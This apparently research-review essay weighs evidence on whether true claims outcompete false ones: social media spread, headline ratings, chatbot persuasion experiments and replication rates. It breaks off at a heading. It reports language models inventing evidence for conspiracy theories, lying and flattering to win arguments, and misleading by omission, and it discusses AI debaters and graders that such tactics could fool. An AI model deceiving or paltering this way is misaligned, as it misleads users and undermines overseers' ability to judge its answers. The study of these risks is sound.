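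The advantage also seems to come more from the poor performance of some good sites than from the appeal of bad ones. Links to well-known outlets such as *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and Reuters drew comparatively little engagement. The overall pattern remained when the researchers controlled for paywalls. Many followers may have already seen these outlets' stories elsewhere, which would fit the novelty explanation, but the data can't confirm or rule this out.

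Mosleh and colleagues use the publisher's reliability as a stand-in for accuracy because nobody can fact-check 11 million posts. But an unreliable site can report an earthquake correctly, and Reuters sometimes makes mistakes. The extra engagement with unreliable sites might even go to their true stories, if those are the more sensational ones. The study is therefore good evidence about which outlets attract reactions, but only indirect evidence that false claims get more engagement than true ones. It also leaves out Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, and users who always link to sources of similar quality have little influence on the result.

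### Human taste or the ranking formula

What spreads on social media depends on which posts platforms choose to show as well as on how people react to them. Mastodon has no ranking algorithm and shows posts in chronological order, and Mosleh and colleagues found that the advantage of low-quality links was particularly strong there. On X, the only platform with data on views, lower-quality links also got more views, but quality was only a fifth as strongly related to views as to engagement. Both results suggest that the preference for low-quality links starts with users, but they don't show how much extra reach a platform gives to the posts users react to.

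Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, examined this using the ranking code that X published in March 2023. For each post it might show, X's system predicts the probability that the user will reply, repost, like and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

$$S = 13.5\,p_{\text{reply}} + 1.0\,p_{\text{repost}} + 0.5\,p_{\text{like}} + \dots$$

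Posts with higher scores reach more people. A reply counts 27 times as much as a like, but enough likes and reposts can outweigh a lower chance of a reply. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a reply, a 10% chance of a repost and a 20% chance of a like. Post B has a 5% chance of a reply and a 60% chance each of a repost and a like. Post A scores 1.55 and post B scores 1.575, so B ranks higher even though it is half as likely to get a reply.

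Li and Gao class likes and reposts as instant reactions, and replies and quotes (reposts with a comment added) as thoughtful ones. Many replies on X are not thoughtful, but the mix of reactions does differ with the credibility of the source. In a collection of 40 million posts about the 2024 US election, they compared posts with the same total engagement. Replies made up 33% of the combined replies, reposts and quotes on posts that linked to low-credibility sites, and 46% on posts that linked to mainstream news.

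They then built a simulation of X's ranking and added a threshold. The modified rule multiplies the score by a number between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 if the thoughtful part of the score is well below a threshold θ and close to 1 if it is well above:

$$S_{\text{new}} = S \times \sigma\!\left(\frac{S_{\text{thoughtful}} - \theta}{c}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and *c* sets how sharply the rule takes effect. In the example, the thoughtful part is 1.35 for post A and 0.675 for post B. With θ at 1 and *c* at 0.25, the new scores are about 1.24 for A and 0.34 for B, which puts A far ahead.

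In the simulation, the threshold reduced low-credibility posts' share of total exposure by a relative 5% at θ = 1 and 8% at θ = 2, so a share of 22% would fall to about 21% or 20%. Changing the weights while keeping the simple sum worked much worse. Of 2,083 alternative sets of weights, 74% widened the gap in exposure between low- and high-credibility posts that the threshold was meant to narrow. When Li and Gao tried the weights that X published in August 2026, which cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5, the gap did not change significantly.

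So the ranking formula has a modest effect. It gave posts with low-credibility links somewhat more exposure than they would have had under a rule that required thoughtful responses. In the real data, the average post with a low-credibility link still received only about a third as many views as the average post with a mainstream link. The estimate of the formula's effect comes from a reconstruction that Li and Gao trained on much less data than X has, and nobody has tried the threshold on real users.

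The threshold also failed to single out false claims. Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 posts, and the threshold demoted the posts rated misleading slightly less than the others. They got a similar result with 851 posts, nearly all rated misleading, that carried corrections from Community Notes. These posts relied less on instant reactions than similar posts without a note, so the threshold would demote them slightly less. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* found that such notes cut engagement.

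Li and Gao conclude that predicted reactions carry little information about whether a claim is true. They made some progress only by training a simple classifier on the text of the 400 rated posts and giving it a small weight in the score. The ranking then pushed misleading posts down more than others.

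## Readers judging news headlines and short messages

True headlines do much better than false ones when researchers ask people how accurate a headline is, instead of recording what they repost. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined the results of 67 articles that included this test, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Each participant rated about 20 news items on average, usually a mix of true and false. The true items got higher average accuracy ratings than the false ones in 298 of the 303 comparisons.

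### How large the gap is

The studies used different scales, from yes-or-no answers to seven-point ratings. To compare them, Pfänder and Altay converted each result to Cohen's *d*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings vary:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{true}} - \bar{x}_{\text{false}}}{\sqrt{\left(SD_{\text{true}}^2 + SD_{\text{false}}^2\right)/2}}$$

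Here the *x̄* terms are the average accuracy ratings of true and false news, and the *SD* terms are their standard deviations. Across all the studies, *d* was 1.12, with a 95% interval of 1.01 to 1.22. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen rating of a true headline would be higher than one of a false headline about 79% of the time. That would be a truth advantage of 57 points, although these readers never had to choose between two headlines.

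Results varied much more between studies than chance can explain, so a new study with different headlines could find a very different gap between the ratings of true and false ones. Among the 42,074 readers whose individual ratings were available, 80% rated true news as more accurate than false news on average, but 12% did the reverse.

Discernment doesn't show which kind of mistake people make. Suppose one group of readers accepts 50% of true headlines and 20% of false ones, while another accepts 80% and 50%. Discernment is 30 points in both groups, but the first mostly errs by rejecting true headlines and the second by accepting false ones. Pfänder and Altay found a small bias towards doubt (*d* = 0.32). On a scale from 0 to 1, true news got an average rating of 0.60, which is 0.40 too low, and false news got 0.36, which is 0.36 too high. This bias should matter little to a judge choosing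 between two answers, because it lowers both ratings, but it matters more to a supervisor who must accept or reject a single answer.

### Political agreement

In 31 of the samples, people rated some headlines that suited their politics and some that didn't. They distinguished true from false about equally well in both cases, but they gave lower ratings to headlines that didn't suit their politics, whether true or false. The bias towards doubt was 0.58 for those headlines. For headlines that did suit their politics it was −0.20, a slight lean towards belief that could be due to chance.

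Political slant could still matter when a reader compares two claims. Discernment here compares true and false headlines with the same slant, but in a real dispute the true claim may be the one the reader dislikes. The two bias figures differ by 0.78, which is the sum of the drops in ratings for true and false headlines when they are unwelcome, so each drops by roughly 0.39 standard deviations. If a reader compared an unwelcome true headline with a welcome false one, a gap of 1.12 would shrink to about 0.73, and the reader would rate the true headline higher about 70% of the time instead of 79%.

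Pennycook, Epstein and Mosleh (2021) found that whether a headline fit people's politics affected their willingness to share it more than whether it was true. Political fit changed willingness to share by 19.3 percentage points.

### Why the false headlines were easy to spot

Researchers took most of the false headlines from fact-checking sites and the true ones largely from mainstream news. Pfänder and Altay note that false news tends to be more sensational, surprising and politically slanted than true news. Readers could therefore do well by asking whether a story sounded like ordinary news, even if they knew nothing about the event. This would fail when a true story sounds bizarre or a false one sounds dull. Readers were not clearly better or worse at telling true from false in studies that named the news outlet than in those that didn't, so the useful cues were probably in the headlines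 themselves.

The Twitter study of rumours had the opposite problem, because it included only true stories that fact-checkers had found doubtful enough to check. This may partly explain why false rumours succeeded on Twitter while false headlines received low ratings in experiments.

Three of the 67 articles used headlines collected automatically as news sites published them, instead of drawing on fact-checkers' archives. Fact-checkers or the researchers judged each headline soon afterwards. The 10,170 American participants in these studies showed less discernment than the overall average, and they erred towards believing false headlines rather than doubting true ones. Their task was closer to that of someone supervising an AI system, who has to judge claims that nobody has debunked yet. Like the participants, the supervisor would be trying to judge accuracy, whereas Pfänder and Altay warn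 that people scrolling through a feed may pay less attention to it.

Familiarity with a topic may not help much. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which people judged claims without looking anything up. They accepted 52% of the false claims about topics they barely knew and 66% of those about topics they said they knew well, and they were more confident about the familiar topics. The figures exclude true claims, which people may have accepted even more often, so they don't show that discernment was lower on familiar topics.

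### Messages written to be true or false

Researchers can commission messages themselves so that they don't rely on fact-checkers' choices. *Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that did this, with 4,607 participants. Two experiments used messages meant to persuade readers of a claim, and two used messages meant to attract attention. People wrote the messages in one experiment of each kind, and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model from 2022, wrote them in the other. Some messages had to use information the writer believed to be true, some had to use information the writer believed to be false, and others had no such constraint. A separate group of people then rated the messages.

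Readers found messages meant to be true more persuasive and were more willing to share them. Setionago (2026) reports in *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* that false messages often made readers believe the claim less than before. People who could write whatever they liked mostly stuck to the truth. They did so slightly less when writing for attention, but this gained them no extra engagement.

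An earlier version of the paper, *Truth Wins*, concluded that truth wins in the marketplace of ideas, while the published version says only that truth has an edge. The weaker conclusion fits the evidence better, because the experiments varied whether writers intended to tell the truth rather than whether their claims were true. A writer who believes a myth can follow the instruction to be truthful by repeating it. Some of the advantage may also come from the writers' sincerity, a concern Carro and colleagues raised about debate experiments. And the instruction applied to the information in the message, which can be true even if the claim it supports is false.

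The ratings have a similar limitation. Fay and colleagues found that a message's persuasiveness depended mainly on how true it seemed. This is close to inevitable, since someone who thinks a message is true already accepts much of what it says. A false message would presumably benefit just as much from seeming true.

How willing people were to share a message depended mainly on its positive emotion and how much it encouraged social interaction. Fay and colleagues infer that people prioritize social connection when deciding what to share. True messages did better overall, but a false message might still do better than a true one if it was more positive.

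Selection may explain the success of false rumours on Twitter better than platform design does. The false rumours that reached thousands of people were the most successful of a great many, whereas the false messages in the experiments were new and had not competed for anyone's attention. Setionago suggests that platform design may be responsible, more than human preference, but low-quality links had a particularly strong advantage on Mastodon, which has no ranking algorithm.

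*Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* also found an advantage for true statements. Across 40,968 ratings of climate statements, false ones scored 1.19 points lower than true ones for agreement and 0.93 points lower for persuasiveness. Agreement with false statements was almost the same with a persuasion technique (0.04 points lower) as without one, while true statements that used a technique scored 0.15 points lower than plain ones.

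### How believable people expect the truth to be

The truth had much less of an advantage when viewers had little to judge by except the speaker. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, asked 100 students in San Diego to record two 30-second videos each. For one, they described a real story from the front page of *The New York Times*. For the other, they saw a blank screen and could make up a story. Either video could earn the student $10 if a viewer believed it. The 193 viewers knew that half the videos were false and earned money for guessing correctly.

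Viewers believed 56% of the true videos and 52% of the false ones, an advantage of only four points. The students who made the videos had expected 67% and 51%, so on average they were about right about their lies but overestimated belief in their true videos by 11 points. They could predict to some extent which of their true videos would be convincing, but not which of their lies would be.

Plausibility was a weaker cue here than in the headline studies, because the students invented their stories to pass as news and because real front-page news can also sound unlikely. An AI system trained to persuade a judge would be more like these students than like the publishers of sensational headlines, since it would be rewarded for choosing falsehoods that the judge finds believable.

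People who only read about a conversation expected truth to have a similar advantage. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia asked 1,011 Americans about three imaginary exchanges, including one in which a car seller says a dog has never been in the car. On average, 46% thought the buyer would believe the seller if the statement was true, and 27% if it was a lie, although the seller's words were the same in both cases.

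In another experiment, 276 students chose whether to lie or tell the truth in a video. The researchers varied the payment for a lie and whether payment depended on being believed. The table gives the percentage who chose to tell the truth.

| Payment | Only if the viewer believes the video | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| $10 for either video | 94% | 90% |
| $20 for a false video, $10 for a true one | 67% | 18% |

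When lying paid double, most students told the truth if they had to be believed to get the money, but few did if the money was guaranteed. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia conclude that people are honest partly because they think the truth is more persuasive.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of this belief, because honesty also cost more when payment was guaranteed. Under the first group's expectations, a lie was worth $10.20 on average (51% of $20) and the truth $6.70 (67% of $10), so honesty cost $3.50. With guaranteed payment it cost $10, which would tempt more people to lie even if none of them held this belief. Given how often viewers actually believed the videos, honesty would have cost $4.80, so the students' mistake made it look only $1.30 cheaper than it was. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia also explain the choices partly by a dislike of lying and an aversion to risk.

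However large this protection is, it would be unreliable in an AI debater. A system trained on its wins and losses would get direct feedback on how often lies succeed, so it might not share the students' optimism.

### Misleading people with true facts

These experiments all sort messages into true and false. But speakers can also mislead people by choosing which true statements to make, a practice called paltering. *JANUS* (2026) examines paltering in language models.

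Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025), in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, tested how much a writer gains by lying rather than selecting true facts. They used language models to write news articles that were positive or negative about their subject. Some articles contained only accurate facts selected from mainstream media reports, while others contained exaggerations or fabrications. The fabrications strongly affected readers' feelings and opinions, but no more than the selected facts did.

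True facts are often a good reason to change one's mind. But if readers who see a positive selection of facts and readers who see a negative one end up with different views of the same subject, at least one group has moved away from what the full evidence supports.

Leaving out true facts can mislead a reader more than adding a false one. Suppose ten facts bear on whether a policy works. Four of them each double the odds that it does, and the other six each halve them. Starting from even odds, a reader who sees all ten should conclude that the policy has a 20% chance of working (odds of 2⁴ to 2⁶). A reader who sees only the four favourable facts, and assumes there are no others, will put the chance at 94%. A reader who sees all ten plus one invented favourable fact will put it at only 33%.

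People often pass on accurate information without being paid to. Ndiaye (2026) let 1,200 American adults decide whether to send accurate immigration statistics to people with mistaken beliefs about immigration. Participants sent the statistics more than 80% of the time, but were about eight percentage points more likely to do so when the facts suited their politics.

Any test that checks claims one by one will miss misleading selection. An article with only the four favourable facts would get a perfect score, while the article with all ten facts and one invented claim would fail, even though it leaves readers much closer to the truth. For the same reason, how well readers tell true headlines from false ones is weak evidence of how well they would notice a slanted selection of true ones. If developers rewarded a model only for the accuracy of its individual statements, it could learn to mislead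 by leaving facts out instead of inventing them.

Readers can protect themselves by assuming that a writer who leaves something out has a reason to, as the economists' unravelling argument predicts they will. But this works only if they know that the missing information exists. A checker who sees only the four facts may not know about the other six, but an opponent who has read the same evidence as the writer can point them out.

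## Conversations with chatbots told to argue for true or false claims

When someone asks a chatbot for advice, usually nobody points out what the answer left out. Several research teams have studied this situation by instructing a chatbot to argue for a true or false claim, then measuring what listeners believed or chose. Listeners could ask questions and object, but nobody argued the other side, so these experiments resemble consultancy rather than debate.

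### Conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people whose ratings fell between 25 and 75. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and in three of the experiments its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Participants typically sent four or five messages and then rated the theory again.

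The researchers checked these conspiracy theories with a language model that searches the web. It rated 91% as false and 2% as true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from a 4-point advantage for the conspiracy theory to a 1-point advantage for the truth. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, which raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against it, again with no significant difference. The standard model's safeguards rarely stopped it, since it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was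 told to.

The averages don't show that large shifts were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. In the first experiment, 16% of them moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that the pro-conspiracy chatbot convinced many people that the theory might have some merit, while the debunking one persuaded fewer people but led them to abandon it more completely. They had not planned this comparison but found the same pattern in the fourth experiment. An overseer who acted only when nearly certain might therefore do better than the averages suggest.

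The paper reports conflicting results on which chatbot people preferred. In the first two experiments, participants rated the pro-conspiracy chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative, and the abstract repeats this. But when Costello and colleagues pooled all the conversations in which the chatbot followed its instructions, across all four experiments, participants rated the debunking chatbot 0.23 standard deviations higher. The first two experiments supply about half of those conversations. Both results can be right only if participants in the other two experiments strongly favoured the debunking chatbot, so the ratings are poor evidence for either side.

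### Telling the chatbot to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. They also had a language model fact-check the chatbots' claims. The table shows the change in belief and the percentage of claims rated false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief, arguing for the theory | Belief, arguing against | False claims, for | False claims, against |
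|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The instruction cut the misleading effect by almost two-thirds, from 11.9 points to 4.6, and left debunking about as effective as before. The misleading effect shrank partly because the chatbot failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and in those it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, so it must have risen by about 8 points in the rest to produce the overall average of 4.6. This implies that slightly less than half of the reduction came from the chatbot's failure to promote the theory, and the remainder came from weaker arguments.

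The fairest comparison of the arguments themselves leaves out the conversations in which the model wouldn't promote the theory. Without those conversations, the pro-conspiracy effect was 3.1 points smaller than the debunking effect (95% interval 0.1 to 6.1). This is some evidence that honesty gives the truth an advantage, but the interval barely excludes zero, and the researchers did not preregister the third experiment.

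Even the honest chatbot increased belief in theories that were mostly false. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, in which a chatbot that can't invent evidence still emphasises suggestive facts and leaves out the context that explains them. In each of the first three experiments, belief still rose in the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. But accuracy wasn't randomly assigned, so these conversations may have concerned theories with more real evidence behind them.

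Training on human feedback may make an AI assistant's paltering (misleading people with true statements) more harmful. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) estimates that paltering reduced the value of users' decisions in a marketplace task by 0.49 units before this training and by 0.89 units after it.

### Newer models and what people would post

In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues used four newer models with their normal safeguards and again let them invent evidence. Three of the four readily promoted the theories.

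| Model | Followed instructions to promote the theory | Belief, arguing for the theory | Belief, arguing against | False claims, for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |

The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly did not follow the instruction to mislead. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to promote it, and refused in another 15.6%. Belief in those theories fell by 14 points on average. A developer can therefore build a model that favours the truth even when a user asks it not to. But this protects only the people who use that model, and someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory can choose another.

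Among the other three models, those that made fewer false claims increased belief more. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this ordering does not support the idea that lies are especially persuasive.

Participants in this experiment also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the percentage who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 points, and the percentage who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. The three models that promoted the theories increased support in posts by 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. When the chatbot followed its instructions, debunking changed posts about three times as much as promotion did. In the full sample it changed them 28 times as much, but much of that difference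 came from GPT-5.2's refusals to promote the theories.

The truth therefore had an advantage in what people would post but not in what they believed. Debunking reduced people's willingness to spread the theory even when it didn't reduce their belief in it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because sharing something false could hurt their reputation.

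This seems to contradict the Twitter study, in which users reposted false rumours more than true ones, but the posts here were imaginary, and participants had to write them instead of pressing a button. The typical person's caution may also matter less on a real network such as Twitter, where a few widely reposted rumours produced most of the gap between false and true ones.

### Reasoning questions and the listener's confidence

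*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions with a definite right answer. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The researchers chose difficult questions, and participants got only about half of them right.

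Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, which was told to defend one answer and allowed to lie. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, which gave it a track record. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. It was right in about half of these final conversations, except in the third experiment, where it always argued for a wrong answer against people who were confident of the right one.

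In the first experiment, with 123 students, the advisor won the fifth conversation 82% of the time when it argued for a false answer and 76% of the time when it argued for a true one. The difference was not statistically significant. Because the advisor always disagreed, these figures also give the students' accuracy afterwards. Half of them began with the wrong answer, and 76% of those switched to the right one. The other half began with the right answer, and only 18% of those kept it:

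$$a = \frac{0.76 + (1 - 0.82)}{2} = 0.47$$

Before the conversation, 51% had been right. The advisor changed most people's minds without making them more accurate.

For this test, the researchers picked the questions that the students felt least sure about. In the first conversation, which used questions the students felt confident about, the advisor did better with true answers than with false ones (81% to 61%), though this difference could also have been due to chance. Jones and colleagues then combined the first and fifth conversations with AI advisors from all four experiments. In the 677 conversations where the advisor disagreed with the participant, it won 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones.

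This 10-point truth advantage depended on the listener's confidence. In the researchers' statistical model, it was about 1 point for people who were 50% confident in their original answer and about 17 points for people who were 90% confident. Nearly all of this difference arose because people who were right were much harder to mislead when they were confident. People who were wrong accepted correction almost as readily when they were confident as when they were less confident.

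So people resist false arguments best when they already have the right answer and feel sure of it. That is little help to someone who consults a chatbot because they don't know the answer. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their original answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. The result may also explain why Costello and colleagues found no truth advantage in average belief, since they chose people who were unsure.

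The advantage seems to come from the arguments rather than from the answers looking more plausible. In part of the third experiment, participants never learned whether the advisor had been right. When the advisor disagreed with them in their first four discussions, it won 81% of the time with true answers and 48% with false ones. Other participants saw only a message saying that a particular answer was correct, with no reasons. They switched to true answers 25% of the time and to false ones 32%. Claidière and colleagues found a similar contrast between arguing for an answer and only showing it.

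True claims sometimes won because the chatbot conceded. AI advisors conceded in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of 1,467 where they had to defend a true one. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, and GPT-4.5 conceded 54% of the time when it had to argue for day 5. Excluding all concessions reduced the combined truth advantage to just below statistical significance, although the link with confidence remained. OpenAI's GPT-5, the advisor in the fourth experiment, never conceded in its 702 conversations.

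### Human persuaders and a quiz for money

The fourth experiment also used people as advisors and tested participants on questions they felt confident about. Human advisors won 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, while GPT-5 won 78% and 63%. True answers had a significant advantage overall, as Jones and colleagues had predicted. The advantage was 32 percentage points with human advisors and 15 with GPT-5, though the GPT-5 result narrowly missed significance. There were too few conversations to show that the two advantages differ.

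Human advisors were especially bad at defending falsehoods they didn't believe. They won 43% of the time when they argued for a false answer they had chosen themselves, but only 26% when they had originally chosen the true one. Without this insincerity, the truth advantage shrank from 48 points to 13. This supports Carro and colleagues' objection that experiments can exaggerate truth's advantage by making people argue for claims they think are false.

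None of the four experiments tied participants' pay to their answers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid 888 people for correct answers on a ten-question quiz that included trivia and forecasts. Some worked alone, and others chatted about each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human persuader. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader had to defend.

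| Condition | Correct answers | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 70.2% | |
| Claude argues for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 |
| Human argues for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 |
| Claude argues for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 |
| Human argues for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans when arguing for both right and wrong answers. Whether truth had an advantage depends on the measure. Claude's arguments for right answers raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, and its arguments for wrong answers lowered it by 15.1. For human persuaders, the rise and fall were equal. But people working alone got only 29.8% of the questions wrong, so accuracy had less room to rise than to fall. Claude's true arguments corrected about 41% of those errors, while its false arguments turned about 22% of the right answers into wrong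 ones. For human persuaders, the figures were 26% and 11%.

The second count is closer to what Jones and colleagues measured, the chance of persuading someone who disagrees, but it probably makes true claims look more persuasive than they are. People who get a trivia question right often know the answer, while many who get it wrong are guessing and have little reason to resist persuasion. Better evidence would come from comparing people who were equally sure of right and wrong answers, as Jones and colleagues did.

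Liu and colleagues found similar results in a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. From a baseline of 75.3%, accuracy rose by 8.3 points when the model argued for right answers and fell by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong ones.

### Why the more persuasive chatbots were less accurate

The largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes a chatbot persuasive in experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The most effective of its eight prompts told the chatbot to focus on facts and evidence. This prompt moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive, and it also beat prompts to use storytelling or appeal to the listener's moral values. Averaged over the prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated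 with a further shift of 0.3 points.

The same methods tended to make the chatbots less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when given the facts-and-evidence prompt, and 62% of them were accurate. With other prompts, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. The researchers also trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and had open-source chatbots use the highest-scoring reply. This made the chatbots 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the percentage of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

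A chatbot that makes more claims at lower accuracy can still make more accurate claims in total. Suppose it goes from 10 claims at 78% accuracy to 25 claims at 62%. The listener now hears about 15 or 16 accurate claims instead of 8, and 9 or 10 inaccurate ones instead of 2. Either increase could explain why the chatbot became more persuasive, so this result doesn't show that falsehoods are more persuasive than truths.

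Hackenburg and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. When they told one model to use fabricated information, its percentage of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it became no more persuasive. This test is weak, because the instruction barely changed the model's accuracy. But once they controlled for the total number of claims, chatbots that made more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive. They therefore favour the view that errors are a by-product of making more claims. Nothing in the data suggests that false claims are more persuasive, but the study can't measure whether true claims have an advantage, since most political opinions have no established correct answer.

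Costello and colleagues offer an explanation for both their results and these. Listeners respond to the number of statements that look like facts, and can't check those statements during a conversation. A chatbot free to invent evidence can therefore supply as much of it for a false conclusion as for a true one.

Their first experiment allows a rough test of whether listeners disregarded false claims. About 26.5% of the pro-conspiracy claims were false, compared with 11.8% of the debunking ones. If listeners had noticed and ignored every false claim, both sides had made equally many claims, and all the remaining claims had been equally persuasive, promotion would have been about 17% less effective than debunking, or 2 points weaker. Instead it was 1.5 points stronger, and the 95% interval rules out its being more than 1 point weaker. Listeners evidently failed to reject many of the false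 claims. The second experiment's results are too imprecise to show whether the same was true there.

The number of claims can't fully explain persuasion, however. Conversations in Costello and colleagues' first three experiments contained almost the same number of concrete claims about the theory (about 12 or 13), yet the instruction to be accurate greatly weakened the case for conspiracies. Listeners must also respond to how strongly the apparent facts support the conclusion. Facts that support a false theory are often scarce or weak, and a chatbot that is free to lie can invent stronger evidence.

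In Jones and colleagues' experiments, AI advisors that had the option to lie made false statements in 94% of conversations where they defended a false answer. Persuaders of either kind used misleading statements without also using false ones in only 1.4% of conversations.

Style may matter too. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's use of words such as "completely" and "totally" best explained its advantage over human persuaders, although it also wrote about five times as many words as they did. Jones and colleagues found that advisors who flattered the participant in their first message were more likely to succeed. Neither team varied these features experimentally, so they may only accompany something else that persuades people. But a chatbot could use emphatic words and flattery to argue for either side.

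### Track records and corrections

A listener who can't check a claim might still learn whether to trust its source. Jones and colleagues tested this by telling some participants the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often participants accepted the AI advisor's answer in the fifth conversation, depending on whether the advisor had been right or wrong in all four earlier ones.

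| Participants | Always right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of their answer, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and right, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and right, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an advisor that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had been right every time (the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). Some of these participants had rejected its false claims in earlier conversations, but they didn't trust it less later. Feedback helped considerably, but 61% of the unsure participants still followed an advisor they had just seen get all four questions wrong. They also couldn't tell whether it had made honest mistakes or been told to mislead them.

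Liu and colleagues' quiz takers did become warier. Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while its success with right answers did not fall significantly. People also followed Claude less after a question where it argued for the wrong answer and they stayed at least 80% confident in the right one. They had a financial reason to pay attention, which Jones and colleagues' participants lacked. But a decline of 1.6 points per question is slow when a single bad decision could do serious harm.

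Correcting the false claims directly worked better. After each pro-conspiracy conversation, Costello and colleagues told participants that the chatbot might have used false information, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the debunking side also got a correction, and the effect of the debunking persisted.

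This second speaker could see the whole earlier conversation, including the first chatbot's secret instructions, and it spoke last, to people whom the researchers had just warned. An opponent in a debate would have to win the judge's trust without these advantages.

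## Scientific findings that fail to replicate

Unlike the chatbot experiments, science has trained readers and rivals who can answer a weak argument, and a false claim has to hold up for years instead of a few minutes. Researchers test claims through replication, repeating a study with new data to see whether its result holds.

### How often findings replicate

In 2015, a group of psychologists called the Open Science Collaboration published its attempts to repeat 100 studies from three leading journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, one that chance alone would rarely produce. Only 36% of the replications found one. Camerer and colleagues then repeated 18 economics experiments (2016) and 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* (2018).

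The newest results come from SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It involved 865 researchers and published its main findings in three *Nature* papers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). One of them, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), retested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018.

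| Project | Findings retested | Replicated | Typical effect compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 100 | 36% | 49% |
| Economics, 2016 | 18 | 61% | 66% |
| *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | 21 | 62% | about 50% |
| SCORE, 2026 | 274 | about 49% | 40% |

In the first three rows, a replication counts as successful if it found a significant effect in the original direction. The SCORE team tried 13 definitions of success and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. So "about half" is a reasonable summary, but a critic or a defender of social science could choose a definition that gives a very different number.

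The drop in effect sizes is harder to explain away. In the SCORE study, the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in an outcome, while one of 0.10 accounts for 1%. So even many of the findings that hold up are much weaker than the original papers reported.

Even when SCORE researchers reran the original analysis on the original data, they got precisely the same result for only about half of the claims, the Center for Open Science reports.

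### What a failed replication shows

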